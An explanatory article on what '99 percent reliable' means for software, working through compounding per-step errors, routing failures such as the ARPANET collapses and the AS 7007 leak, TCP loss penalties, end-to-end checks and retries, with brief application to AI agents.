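# Is 99 percent reliability good enough for software? Error tolerance in routing, safety-critical systems and learned models

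## What "99 percent reliable" can mean

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions and for a stated unit of use, such as one step, one task or one hour. People who build networks and aircraft have long had to decide how high that probability must be. The same question now arises for AI systems, which tend to get most cases right but seldom all of them. Suppose that a router, a flight computer and a language model each get 99 of 100 cases right. The router passes packets of data from one network link to the next, the flight computer turns a pilot's commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces, and the language model takes in text and produces more text. The 99 percent figure alone is not enough to decide which of the three is fit for use.

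The router and the flight computer run deterministic software, which follows explicit rules written by programmers and gives the same output whenever the input and state are the same. It can still be wrong, because a mistaken rule produces the same wrong answer whenever it applies. The language model is a learned model, as is a program that sorts photographs by what they show. A learned model's behaviour comes from fitting to data. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the rule that links a given input to its output, so an inspector cannot read it.

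An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to run searches, call other programs, edit files or change bookings. Errors have higher stakes in an agent than in a chatbot because the agent may act on them, for example by issuing a mistaken refund, before anyone checks.

### A percentage of what

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Two nines is 99 percent, three nines is 99.9, and five nines is 99.999, with each additional nine cutting failures to a tenth. This shorthand doesn't specify what is being counted, such as requests or hours of operation.

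A router that handles a million packets a second and forwards 99 percent of them correctly loses 10,000 packets every second. For a flight computer, the natural unit is an hour in the air, so 99 percent reliability would mean one failure every 100 hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the target of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If the flight computer's failures were catastrophic, they would be ten million times too frequent. For a language model, the unit is less obvious. It could be one answer, one step of a longer job, or the whole job, and 99 percent reliability on whole jobs is a far stronger claim than 99 percent on steps.

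The percentage may also be a share of time. The *Availability Table* in Google's guidance on running large online services allows a service with 99 percent availability to be down for 3.65 days a year, and one with 99.999 percent availability to be down for 5.26 minutes. Those 3.65 days could be a single outage or 36 seconds of downtime in every hour. A person who needs an unbroken connection for an hour would much prefer the single outage, because the service would then run without interruption for the rest of the year. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as readiness for correct service and reliability as continuity of correct service. A service that drops out for 36 seconds every hour is 99 percent available but has no chance of getting through a full hour without failing.

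The usual formula for availability shows why the two differ. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) gives it as the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair. A machine that runs for 99 hours and takes one hour to repair is therefore 99 percent available, and so is one that runs for 99 seconds and takes one second to repair.

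A third way to measure reliability is by the share of requests that succeed. Google's *Embracing Risk* prefers this measure for globally distributed services because some part of such a service is nearly always up, which makes "uptime" meaningless. A service with 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a 99.99 percent target, compared with 25,000 at 99 percent. The result also depends on where reliability is measured. Google put the background error rate of internet providers between 0.01 and 1 percent, so a service that correctly answers 99.99 percent of the requests that reach it may appear only about 99 percent reliable to a user with a bad connection.

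Reliability is harder to measure in AI systems, partly because it is less clear what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that any claim of reliability should rest on a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, though no single part of the system appears to have failed.

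Evidence of reliability also needs a denominator, which may be miles for a car and hours of work or tool calls for an agent. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 "disengagements" (exits from self-driving mode, not crashes) that four companies reported from tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile.

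### From one step to a whole task

Much of what software does comes in steps that all have to go right. Let p be the per-step success rate, the probability that one step (a hop between routers, a call to another program, a decision) is right, and start 10,000 runs of a task with p at 0.99. After the first step 9,900 runs are still good. The second step spoils 1 percent of those and leaves 9,801; the third leaves about 9,703. Every step multiplies what remains by p, so the end-to-end success, the probability that the whole task of n steps comes out right, is

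$$P(\text{task right}) = p^n$$

Reliability engineers use the name Lusser's law for the general form of this rule, in which each part may have its own rate. At 99 percent per step, a task of 15 steps succeeds 86 percent of the time, one of 70 steps 49 percent, and one of 100 steps 37 percent.

The calculation also runs backwards. If the whole task must succeed with probability s, each step needs

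$$p = s^{1/n}$$

To be 99 percent reliable over 15 steps, a system must be about 99.93 percent reliable at each step. That is one error in roughly 1,500 steps, compared with one in 100 for the original system. When the target is high, the error allowed per step is approximately the total permitted error divided by the number of steps. Here, 1 percent divided by 15 is about 0.067 percent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for length. The number of steps at which success falls to s is

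$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

When s is one half, a system that is 99 percent reliable per step lasts 69 steps, one at 99.9 percent lasts about 690, and one at 99.99 percent lasts about 6,900. Sinha and colleagues point out that compounding, usually cited as bad news, also magnifies small improvements. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

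The formula assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, and real systems break both assumptions. Consider 100 tasks of 15 steps each, with errors in 1 percent of the 1,500 steps, or 15 errors. If the errors are scattered at random, about 14 tasks fail, as the formula predicts. If each error lands in a different task, 15 fail. But if all 15 errors fall in the same task, perhaps because the system misread the instructions at the start, the other 99 tasks come out right. A per-step rate of 99 percent over 15 steps is therefore compatible with an end-to-end rate anywhere from 85 to 99 percent, and the formula's prediction is near the bottom of that range. Over 100 steps, the range is 0 to 99 percent. Estimating end-to-end reliability therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster as well as the per-step average. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats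 independent compounding as a useful null model and not as a confirmed law.

The formula also leaves out repair. It counts a task as failed at the first error, whereas a person who mistypes a password can type it again. It also treats every step as necessary, which is often false of real programs. Avižienis and colleagues note that a system may never use the part of its internal state that contains an error, or may overwrite it in time. Repair and unnecessary steps both raise the true success rate above p to the power n. Dependence between steps can raise or lower it, but when the task is short, the rate can rise much further above the formula's result than it can fall below it, as the 15 errors show.

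### Errors that differ in kind

Two systems with the same error rate, measured in the same unit, can affect their users very differently, depending largely on whether anyone notices the errors. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signaled failures, where a checking mechanism detects the problem and raises a warning, from unsignaled ones. Here, an unsignaled failure counts as a silent error, meaning an error that nothing in the system reports when it happens. (Their own term "silent failure" refers to a system that stops producing output altogether, which users tend to notice fairly soon.) A crash is at least visible to the user. Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained apparently AI-generated errors, including references to nonexistent works, which look the same on the page as real ones.

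Errors also differ in whether they can be reversed. A person who reads a wrong draft before it goes out can correct it, but a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. This is why Rabanser and colleagues tie the reliability an agent needs to how much it does on its own. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

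Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Google compares two faults in an application that stores contacts. One occasionally stops profile pictures from loading. The other shows a user's private contacts to somebody else, and in that case the company would take the whole service down while engineers looked for the cause, accepting many more failed requests to prevent a few of the worse kind. The taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues measures harm against the benefit of the service when it works. The harm from a minor failure is about equal to that benefit, while the harm from a catastrophic one is orders of magnitude greater, or too great to compare.

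Engineers also care a good deal about a less obvious property, whether an error recurs. If the same input brings the same error back, trying again is useless, but somebody can reproduce the fault, study it and remove it, or at least learn to avoid it. If the error comes and goes, a second attempt may well succeed, but the cause is harder to find. Avižienis and colleagues call the first kind of fault solid and the second elusive. Most of the faults that remain in large programs are elusive, even when the software is deterministic, because they show up only under rare combinations of requests and internal state, and the state has usually changed by the time anyone tries again.

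For agents, Rabanser and colleagues put a number on recurrence. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, and compute

$$(2 \times \text{share} - 1)^2$$

The consistency score for a task is 1 if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the agent gets it right half the time. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks. Two agents with the same 90 percent accuracy can therefore score differently. An agent that always fails the same 10 tasks in 100 scores 1, while one that fails any task one time in ten scores 0.64 over many runs. Users of the first agent gain nothing by retrying a failed task, but they can learn which tasks not to give it. Users of the second can retry, though they can never be sure that it will get a task right.

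### When the conditions change

A reliability figure applies to the conditions under which it was measured. Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing well when conditions differ from those its builders designed or tested for. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the American standards institute, takes its definitions of both terms from the same international standard. Reliability is the ability to perform without failure for a given interval under given conditions, and robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance across varied circumstances. An image classifier that is right on 99 percent of daylight photographs but performs very badly at night is reliable in daylight but not robust. If a classifier is right 80 percent of the time in any light, it is robust but may still be too inaccurate to be useful.

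Robustness therefore needs a separate test. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's accuracy, change something that should not matter, measure again, and divide the second accuracy by the first, capping the result at 1. The change may be a paraphrase of the instruction ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"), new names for the fields in a database, or a tool that times out.

In use, several such changes usually happen at once. New customers arrive, cameras get dirty, and people start asking about things that did not exist during testing. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a systematic difference between the inputs in training or testing and the inputs in use. The system also changes, and Pan and colleagues argue that the evidence for a reliability claim expires when the model, the documents it draws on or the tools around it change. A 99 percent figure from last spring's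 version may still be right, but confirming it requires a new test.

### Five views

People who disagree about whether 99 percent is good enough mostly start from one of these positions:

- Steps in a chain multiply their errors, so parts that are right 99 percent of the time make a whole that fails far too often.
- A system can repair the errors that it detects, so unreliable parts can make a reliable whole as long as their errors do not stay silent.
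- The tolerable rate of error depends on how much harm one failure does, so no single percentage can serve for all software.
- The right comparison is with whatever the system replaces, which makes mistakes of its own, and not with perfection.
- Learned models fail in a different way from software that follows written rules, so the same percentage does not justify the same trust.

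## Why 99 percent per step fails in routing and other chains

Routing is the strongest case for the view that errors multiply. A packet crosses perhaps 15 routers on its way over the Internet, and each must pass it on correctly. Suppose a manufacturer offers network operators a cheaper router that picks the right next hop 99 percent of the time. On the strict view, they should refuse it at any price, because their customers pay for delivery and a path built from such routers fails too often to be worth having. The details of routing support most of this argument, but the usual arithmetic of multiplying per-step success rates overstates the damage from some routing errors and badly understates the damage from others.

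### How a packet finds its way

A computer that sends a file splits it into packets, usually of about 1,500 bytes, and puts the destination's address on each. A router looks up that address in its forwarding table, which pairs blocks of addresses (prefixes) with outgoing links. Often several entries match, such as one for a whole provider and one for one of its customers, and the router uses the most specific. It sends the packet over that link to the next router, which does the same, so the path is chosen one link at a time. Each packet also carries a counter, which every router lowers by one. A router discards the packet if the counter reaches zero.

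Routers fill these tables by exchanging messages under a routing protocol. In a distance-vector protocol, each router sends its neighbours a list of destinations and its distance to each, in hops or in expected delay. If router B advertises a distance of 3 to some destination, its neighbour A adds its distance to B, say 1, and gets 4. A compares this with the totals through its other neighbours, keeps the lowest, and advertises that in turn, with no independent way to check the distance B sent.

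In a link-state protocol, each router reports only on its own links, listing which neighbours it can reach and with what delay. It sends the report to all its neighbours, and they pass it on to theirs until every router has a copy. Engineers call this flooding. Each router then has a map of the whole network and computes the shortest paths for itself. These paths are consistent with each other as long as all the maps are the same.

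Separately run networks exchange routes using BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol. Each network (an "autonomous system", identified by a number) announces the prefixes, or blocks of IP addresses, that it can reach, along with the list of networks that the traffic would cross. Each network adds its number to the list before passing the announcement on, and rejects any announcement that already contains its number, which prevents loops between networks. Business preferences usually decide among the remaining routes. Cloudflare (2024), which runs a large content delivery network, recommends thinking of BGP as a business policy engine as well as a routing protocol, since a provider normally favours a route through a customer who pays it. The basic protocol does not check whether an announcement is true.

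### One wrong turn in a hundred

If every router picks the wrong next hop 1 percent of the time, the chance that a packet crosses 15 routers without a wrong turn is 0.99^15, or about 86 percent. A request and its reply need two crossings, and the chance that both avoid a wrong turn is 74 percent. For a message of ten packets sent one way, the chance that none takes a wrong turn is 22 percent.

A wrong turn doesn't necessarily lose the packet, though. If every choice is independent, the neighbour that receives the stray packet will probably send it the right way, perhaps straight back, and the router that made the error will choose correctly on the second visit 99 times in 100. The packet then arrives slightly late. Under this assumption, the formula measures how often packets take detours rather than how often they are lost, so it makes the cheap router look much worse than it is.

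But ordinary routers run deterministic software, so a router that is wrong 1 percent of the time probably has wrong entries for 1 percent of destinations. Every packet for those destinations, including resent copies, goes astray until somebody corrects the table. If the errors in different routers' tables are unrelated, a user with 15 routers on each path will have trouble reaching about one destination in seven.

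What happens to a stray packet depends on where it lands. If it reaches a router that has no route for its address, the router drops it, and the harm is limited to the addresses concerned, even when there are many of them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a faulty change that withdrew the routes to about 1,100 customer prefixes, a quarter of those in the affected service. Repairs were finished 6 hours and 7 minutes after the incident began, and the other three quarters of the prefixes kept their routes throughout.

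The packet may instead enter a loop. Router A sends it to B, and B sends it back because B's best route to the destination runs through A. This repeats until the packet's counter reaches zero. With the common starting value of 64, the packet can cross the link some 30 times in each direction. If one packet in 100 does this, the link carries about 30 percent more traffic each way, and correctly routed packets have to queue.

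Routing loops can form even when every router works correctly. *Reliable routing* (Godfrey, 2013) explains that after a link fails, routers may need hundreds of milliseconds to settle on new routes, while a fast link can send a small packet in 10 nanoseconds. At that rate, ten million packets can leave in a tenth of a second, some of them travelling between routers whose maps of the network disagree.

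### False routes spread

A false route announcement draws in traffic that would not otherwise have crossed the faulty router, whereas lost packets and loops mostly hurt traffic that would have crossed it anyway.

An early case comes from the ARPANET, the American research network from which the Internet grew. Its routers, minicomputers called Interface Message Processors (IMPs), used a distance-vector protocol. In 1971 the IMP at Harvard had a faulty memory. According to McQuillan (1973), in *Software Checksumming in the IMP and Network Reliability*, it sometimes sent routing messages that were all zeroes, which the neighbouring IMPs read as zero delay to every destination. No genuine route had a lower delay, so the false information spread from IMP to IMP until, in McQuillan's words, "the whole network was in a shambles".

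BBN, the company that ran the ARPANET, responded by adding a checksum, a number computed from a message's contents that lets the receiver detect changes in transit. The checksum did not prevent another network-wide failure, which McQuillan reported in 1973. A single broken instruction in the program that built one IMP's routing messages filled them with random data. The messages arrived as the IMP had sent them, so their checksums were good. No useful work was possible on the network until the operators halted that one machine.

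According to McQuillan, the hardware errors that BBN was trying to track down in early 1973 occurred once every few hours to once every few days, on machines that handled at least one message a second. At one message a second, an error every three hours is one in 10,800 messages, or about 99.99 percent reliability. That error rate is about a hundredth of the cheap router's, but a single error of the wrong kind could still disable the network.

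BGP spreads false routes farther. On 25 April 1997, a router at MAI Network Services, an American provider (network number 7007), received about 23,000 routes from a customer. Bono (1997), writing for MAI in *7007 Explanation and Apology*, concedes that the company had not filtered what this customer could send. For reasons Bono could not explain, the router then split the routes into smaller blocks, more than 73,000 at last count, and removed the record of the networks they had come through.

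Both changes made the damage worse. Routers prefer the most specific entry, so they choose a small false block over the larger genuine one that contains it, however roundabout the path. With the record gone, MAI appeared to be the origin of all those addresses. Other networks also no longer found their own numbers in the list, so they had no reason to reject the routes.

Freedman (1997), who worked at another provider, describes in *7007* finding the routes at Sprint, UUNET and MCI, three of the big backbone networks of the time. His team kept clearing them, but they kept coming back. MAI shut down its routing session with Sprint after 15 minutes, rebooted the router after 30, and unplugged everything after 45. Ten minutes later, Sprint called to say that it could still see routes from the unplugged router. According to a report in RISKS Digest (1997), some providers lost contact with nearly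 all of the American backbone for up to three hours, and about 50,000 addresses pointed to MAI.

The formula underestimates this kind of damage because it uses the wrong exponent. For lost packets, n is the number of routers on the path. For false routes that nobody filters, n is closer to the number of routers anywhere whose announcements can reach that path. If each router in a network of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of sending out a false route that spreads, the path has a 90 percent chance of getting through a day unharmed. That chance would be 99.85 percent if only the 15 routers on the path mattered. If each of the 1,000 routers has a 1 in 100 chance, as the cheap model might, the path's chance falls to 0.004 percent.

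Such errors still happen. Herdes and Strickx's *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (2026) describes a route leak, in which an automated configuration change made one Cloudflare router in Miami pass on routes from some neighbouring networks to others that should not have received them. Other networks' traffic then flowed into Miami, where it congested some links and firewall filters discarded part of it. An operator reversed the change after 25 minutes. ThaiCERT's *Cloudflare Explains 12 Gbps Traffic Drop Caused by BGP Leak* (2026) puts the lost traffic at up to 12 gigabits per second.

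### When the messages themselves are the load

A network can also collapse even when all its routes are correct. By 1980 the ARPANET had moved to a link-state protocol, in which each IMP reported only on its own links and so could not advertise a short route to everywhere. The network still became unusable for several hours on 27 October 1980. Rosen (1981), in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, traced the cause to three copies of one message.

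Each routing update carried a sequence number from 0 to 63, so that an IMP could tell a new update from an old one by the same sender. After 63 the count started again at 0, so "newer" could not simply mean "higher". Update n counted as newer than update m if

$$n > m \text{ and } n - m \le 32, \quad \text{or} \quad n < m \text{ and } m - n > 32$$

An IMP that received a newer update stored it and sent it to all its neighbours. It discarded older ones.

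IMP 50 had issued an update with the number 44. Both IMP 50 and its neighbour IMP 29 were malfunctioning, and Rosen thinks it likely that one of them dropped bits from its stored copy of the number while resending the update. In binary, 44 is 101100. Dropping one bit gives 101000, which is 40, and dropping a second gives 001000, which is 8. Under the rule, 44 is newer than 40, 40 is newer than 8, and 8 is newer than 44. Whichever copy an IMP held, another counted as newer, so the IMPs accepted all three and passed them round endlessly.

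The IMPs spent so much processor time and memory on this that they could no longer exchange the short messages neighbours use to confirm that a line works, so they marked good lines as dead. Restarting a single IMP did not help, because its neighbours sent it the same updates again. IMP 50 was off the network throughout. The engineers found a remedy within an hour, a patch that made all IMPs ignore updates from IMP 50. Delivering it took several more hours, because they could reach the IMPs only over the failed network.

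Rosen notes that the routes stayed correct and consistent the whole time. The IMPs would have scored 100 percent on their choice of next hop that afternoon.

Something similar seems to have grounded American aviation on 13 November 2026. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the FAA's telecommunications network experienced about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed older equipment and interrupted the data that controllers use to monitor aircraft and communicate with pilots. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the trouble spread to 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres and that the ground stop lasted from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router,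 which a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre had made worse.

That account comes from a company with a stake in the matter, and it is incomplete. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) points out that 68 devices of the same model were already running, and that L3Harris did not say why this one caused so much trouble. If only that unit misbehaved, 68 of the 69 worked, or 98.6 percent. L3Harris also said that it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. That would put the success rate per upgrade above 99.9 percent, yet this one upgrade led to the longest American ground stop since September 2001.

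### What small losses cost the layer above

Even an error that doesn't spread can do disproportionate harm to software that depends on the network. TCP, the protocol that most Internet programs have long used to exchange data, resends lost packets so that a file arrives complete. But the classic versions of TCP also slow down after each loss, because they treat it as a sign of congestion.

The cost follows from two rules. TCP keeps a limited number of packets in flight, its window. The window grows by one packet per round trip, and each loss halves it. If it peaks at W packets, it climbs from W/2 back to W over W/2 round trips, with an average of 3W/4, and so sends 3W²/8 packets between one loss and the next. If a share q of packets goes missing, the number sent per loss is also 1/q. Setting the two equal gives an average window of √(3/(2q)), and since TCP sends one window per round trip,

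$$\text{throughput} \approx \frac{\text{packet size}}{\text{round-trip time}} \times \sqrt{\frac{3}{2q}}$$

Mathis, Semke and colleagues (1997) published this result in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*. On a long-distance connection with a typical round trip of 100 milliseconds and 1,460 bytes of data per packet, 1 percent loss limits TCP to an average of about 12 packets per round trip, or 1.4 megabits per second, however fast the line is. With 0.01 percent loss, the average rises to 14 megabits per second. Filling a line of one gigabit per second would require a loss rate of about one packet in 49 million. On a network that delivers 99 percent of packets, a single classic TCP connection therefore leaves nearly all of a fast long-distance line unused.

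This penalty comes from the design of TCP, and a different design can largely avoid it. CUBIC, the default in Linux, regains speed faster on long, fast links but still slows down when it detects a loss. The formula mostly does not apply to BBR, which Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues at Google presented in *BBR: Congestion-Based Congestion Control* (2016). BBR estimates the path's capacity and minimum delay and sends at the rate they imply, so a stray loss does not slow it down. In Google's test on a 100-megabit-per-second link, CUBIC lost nine tenths of its throughput at 0.1 percent loss, while BBR stayed close to the maximum up to 5 percent. Later versions of BBR do slow down when losses pass a threshold, because the original could crowd out other traffic.

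The success rates of steps that run in parallel also multiply if the task has to wait for all of them. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) considers a server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more for one request in 100. If a user's request needs answers from 100 such servers, all of them are quick only 37 percent of the time, as in a chain of 100 steps, so 63 percent of requests are slow. Even if only one answer in 10,000 is slow, almost one in five requests that need 2,000 servers will be slow. Nothing has failed in the usual sense, since every server eventually returns a correct answer.

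### The Internet was useful anyway

A network doesn't have to be nearly perfect for people to use it. Internet use kept growing in the 1990s despite serious routing faults, which Paxson (1996) measured in *End-to-End Routing Behavior in the Internet* with traceroute, a program that lists the routers on a path. He found such faults in 1.5 percent of observations in late 1994 and 3.3 percent a year later. According to the part of the paper that Godfrey reproduces, the first sample was 6,991 attempts between 27 sites and the second was 37,097 between 33. Loops that lasted beyond the end of the measurement appeared about once in 700 attempts both times, and some went on for hours, which surprised Paxson. The true fault rates were probably higher, because 5 to 8 percent of attempts failed outright, and some of those failures may have hidden a broken route.

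Paxson's figures refute the claim that a network is worthless unless it gets well over 99 percent of paths right. But they are rates per path, so they don't show that 99 percent reliability per router is enough. If errors are independent, each router on a 15-router path must be right about 99.8 percent of the time for the path to be free of faults 96.7 percent of the time. The 1994 figure implies 99.9 percent. On that assumption, the routers of the day had roughly a fifth to a tenth of the error rate of 99 percent routers, which would have spoiled 14 percent of these paths. His data don't show whether people would have put up with that.

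An average over ordinary weeks also gives little information about errors that spread. Each of Paxson's two samples covered about seven weeks, and the second ended sixteen months before the AS 7007 incident. A network that collapsed for three hours once a year would still be available 99.97 percent of the time.

The objection is stronger when applied to today's Internet, where route leaks are common and most users never hear of them. APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) describes how the American provider Cox announced about 4,650 extra routes for about three hours, equal to 0.5 percent of the Internet's routing table for IPv4, the older and still widespread form of address. APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) argues that many reported leaks, perhaps most, are merely "ephemeral". Even a false route that spreads widely may do little harm. In June 2024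 one made Cloudflare's public address-lookup service unreachable from more than 300 networks in 70 countries, but Cloudflare said it affected less than 1 percent of users in Britain and Germany.

So whether a false route spreads depends largely on whether neighbouring networks accept it. The blog post *BGP- and Car Safety* blames most BGP trouble on operators who don't use its safeguards, such as a cap on the number of routes a neighbour may send, which engineers already had in the 1990s. MAI's missing filter fits that diagnosis. Recent figures give it some support, though they come from Curator, a company that sells network protection. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) reports that the number of networks announcing other people's addresses as their own fell by 38.2 percent in a year, which Curator attributes to wider use of a check on who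 may announce which addresses. That check does not stop route leaks, and the number of networks causing them fell by only 6.4 percent.

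## How detection and retries make unreliable parts usable

Internet routers do not guarantee delivery. They provide best-effort service, forwarding a packet if they can and otherwise dropping it, often without telling the sender. The computers at the two ends must repair the losses. Under TCP, the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives, and the sender resends whatever goes unacknowledged for too long. This arrangement is the strongest case for the view that 99 percent reliability can be enough. If the two computers detect and repair every loss, a file can cross an unreliable network and arrive complete, though perhaps slowly.

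### The check at the end

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes the classic argument for this design. Its example is a program that copies a file from computer A's disk to computer B's disk. A's disk may return bad data. Software on either machine may introduce errors while moving the data in memory, or a memory chip may fail briefly. The network may lose, alter or duplicate packets, and either computer may crash halfway through.

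Guarding each of these steps separately would require, among other things, every program involved to be correct. Saltzer and colleagues suggest storing a checksum with the file instead. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If it matches the stored checksum, the copy is good; otherwise, A starts again. This single check covers the disks, the memory, the software and the network.

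Even if the network guaranteed that every packet arrived intact, the copying program would still need its final check, because bad disks or memory could still corrupt the file. With that check in place, the guarantee affects only how often A must start again, not whether the copy eventually comes out right. According to the end-to-end argument, only the application at the ends has enough information to make sure that the job is done, so a partial check inside the network is worth having only if it improves performance.

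Saltzer and colleagues had seen files corrupted at MIT for lack of a final check. Several local networks there were connected by gateways, and each hop from one gateway to the next had its own checksum, so programmers assumed that the network was reliable. But one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data from its input buffer to its output buffer. The checksums missed the error because the swap happened after the check on the incoming link and before the checksum for the outgoing link was computed. Many source files of an operating system crossed this gateway repeatedly, and some of them were corrupted. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

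That gateway was 99.9999 percent reliable per byte, but a 20,000-byte file would still have had a 2 percent chance of damage on each crossing and a 63 percent chance after 50 crossings.

Modern equipment leaves a similar gap. Ethernet, the usual technology for local networks, protects each packet with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a stronger kind of checksum. But switches that change a packet's header have to recalculate the CRC before sending the packet on, so the CRC does not protect data from end to end, as *Ethernet Checksums Are Not Good Enough for Storage* (2015) notes.

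### What three attempts achieve

On a path of 15 hops that each work 99 percent of the time, 86 percent of packets arrive. If the sender makes up to three attempts, and the attempts fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

$$(1 - 0.99^{15})^3 \approx 0.14^3 \approx 0.003$$

So about 0.3 percent of packets fail to arrive, which makes the whole path more reliable than any single hop. Packets need only 1.16 attempts on average.

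Retrying on each hop is more reliable than retrying from end to end. If every router makes up to three attempts to pass the packet on, a hop fails once in a million times and a 15-hop path fails about 15 times in a million, which is about 180 times less often than with three end-to-end attempts. It also takes fewer transmissions, because a packet lost on the fourteenth hop doesn't have to repeat the first thirteen. With unlimited retries, delivering a packet over 15 hops takes about 15.2 transmissions if the routers do the retrying and 16.3 if only the sender does. Over 100 hops, the figures are 101 and 173.

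But these calculations include only losses on the links. Retries between routers would not have helped at MIT, where both links worked and the damage happened between them.

The final check is a poor way to deal with frequent losses. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that drops one packet in 100. If the copying program checks only the finished file and starts again whenever something is missing, a file of 1,000 packets gets through whole about once in 23,000 attempts. If lost packets are resent one by one, about 1,010 transmissions are enough. Either the network or the copying program can detect and resend lost packets. Doing this in the network may be faster, but then applications that don't need it also bear the overhead.

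Retries of either kind depend on four conditions:

- Something detects the error.
- Repeating the step does no harm.
- The retry does not fail for the same reason as the first attempt.
- There is time for it.

### How many errors get past the checksum

TCP puts a 16-bit checksum on each packet. The receiver discards any packet that doesn't match its checksum, and the sender resends it when no acknowledgment arrives, just as it would if the packet had been lost.

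Stone and Partridge (2000), in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*, tested how well error detection works on real traffic. Between one packet in 1,100 and one in 32,000 failed the TCP checksum, even on links where the CRC should have missed only one error in 4 billion. Most of the damage must therefore have happened where the CRC gave no protection, such as in router memory or the sending computers' software. They sorted the bad packets into nearly 100 patterns, which explained about half of the errors. They also estimated that between one packet in 16 million and one in 10 billion carries an error that the TCP checksum misses.

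The chance of silent damage grows with the amount of data sent. A 4-gigabyte file takes about 2.7 million packets, so its chance of silent damage would be about 16 percent at the worst of these rates and 0.03 percent at the best. Levine, replying on an Internet engineering mailing list to *The TCP and UDP checksum algorithm may soon need updating*, passed on a report that about 20 percent of a set of 4-gigabyte files had arrived corrupted. The recipients discovered this only when they began verifying a checksum for each file, and they could then have the bad ones resent. The report is second-hand, but its figure is close to the 16 percent expected at the worst rate.

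The number of undetected errors can grow even when the share that slips through stays the same. In *Keep it beautiful*, the programmer apenwarr (2008) recalls a faulty network card that wasted nine packets in ten. TCP kept working over it, at about a tenth of the card's normal speed. But a 16-bit checksum misses about one random error in 65,536, and sending a 12-megabyte package over this card took some 80,000 packets. If 72,000 were corrupt, an average of 1.1 would get past the checksum. Apenwarr concludes that virtually every transfer contained wrong bytes, though on these figures it would be about two in three. Because of the retries, anyone who checked only whether the transfer finished would not have seen how bad the card was.

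### When a second copy does harm

A sender that receives no acknowledgement cannot tell whether the message or the acknowledgement was lost. Suppose each has to cross 15 hops, and each hop succeeds 99 percent of the time. After three attempts, the sender still has no acknowledgement in about 1.8 percent of cases, but the message has arrived at least once in roughly five out of six of those. Any further attempt that gets through then delivers a duplicate.

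Repeating a request to read a file is harmless, but repeating an order to pay a supplier may pay the supplier twice. The network can filter out duplicates it creates, but when a user or a program issues a request again, the network treats it as a new message. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that the application has to recognise its own duplicates. In SWALLOW, a distributed storage system, every request to write data named the object and the version, so the storage server could detect a repeated write. A payment system can make retries safe in the same way, by giving each order a number and never paying the same number twice.

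### Retrying by a different path

The calculation with three attempts assumed that each attempt had an independent 86 percent chance of success. A wrong entry in a router's table breaks that assumption because it misdirects the resent copies too.

Google found a version of this problem in its own networks, which have many parallel paths between most pairs of computers. A switch picks a path by feeding the packet's addresses and port numbers (which identify the programs at each end) into a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input. All packets of one connection therefore take the same path. When part of the network fails, some connections lose every packet while others lose none, and TCP keeps resending the lost packets along the same failed path.

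Wetherall, Kabbani and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Network Availability with Protective ReRoute*, describe Google's solution. The switches include one more number in the calculation, the flow label, a field in the header of IPv6 packets. When the sending computer has waited too long for an acknowledgement, it changes the label at random, which very probably puts the connection on a different path. If a share p of the paths has failed, the chance that an affected connection is still stuck after N changes is about

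$$p^N$$

When a quarter of the paths are down, one path change restores 75 percent of the stuck connections, and after three changes only 1.6 percent are still stuck. The computers can do this without locating the fault or waiting for the routers to repair it.

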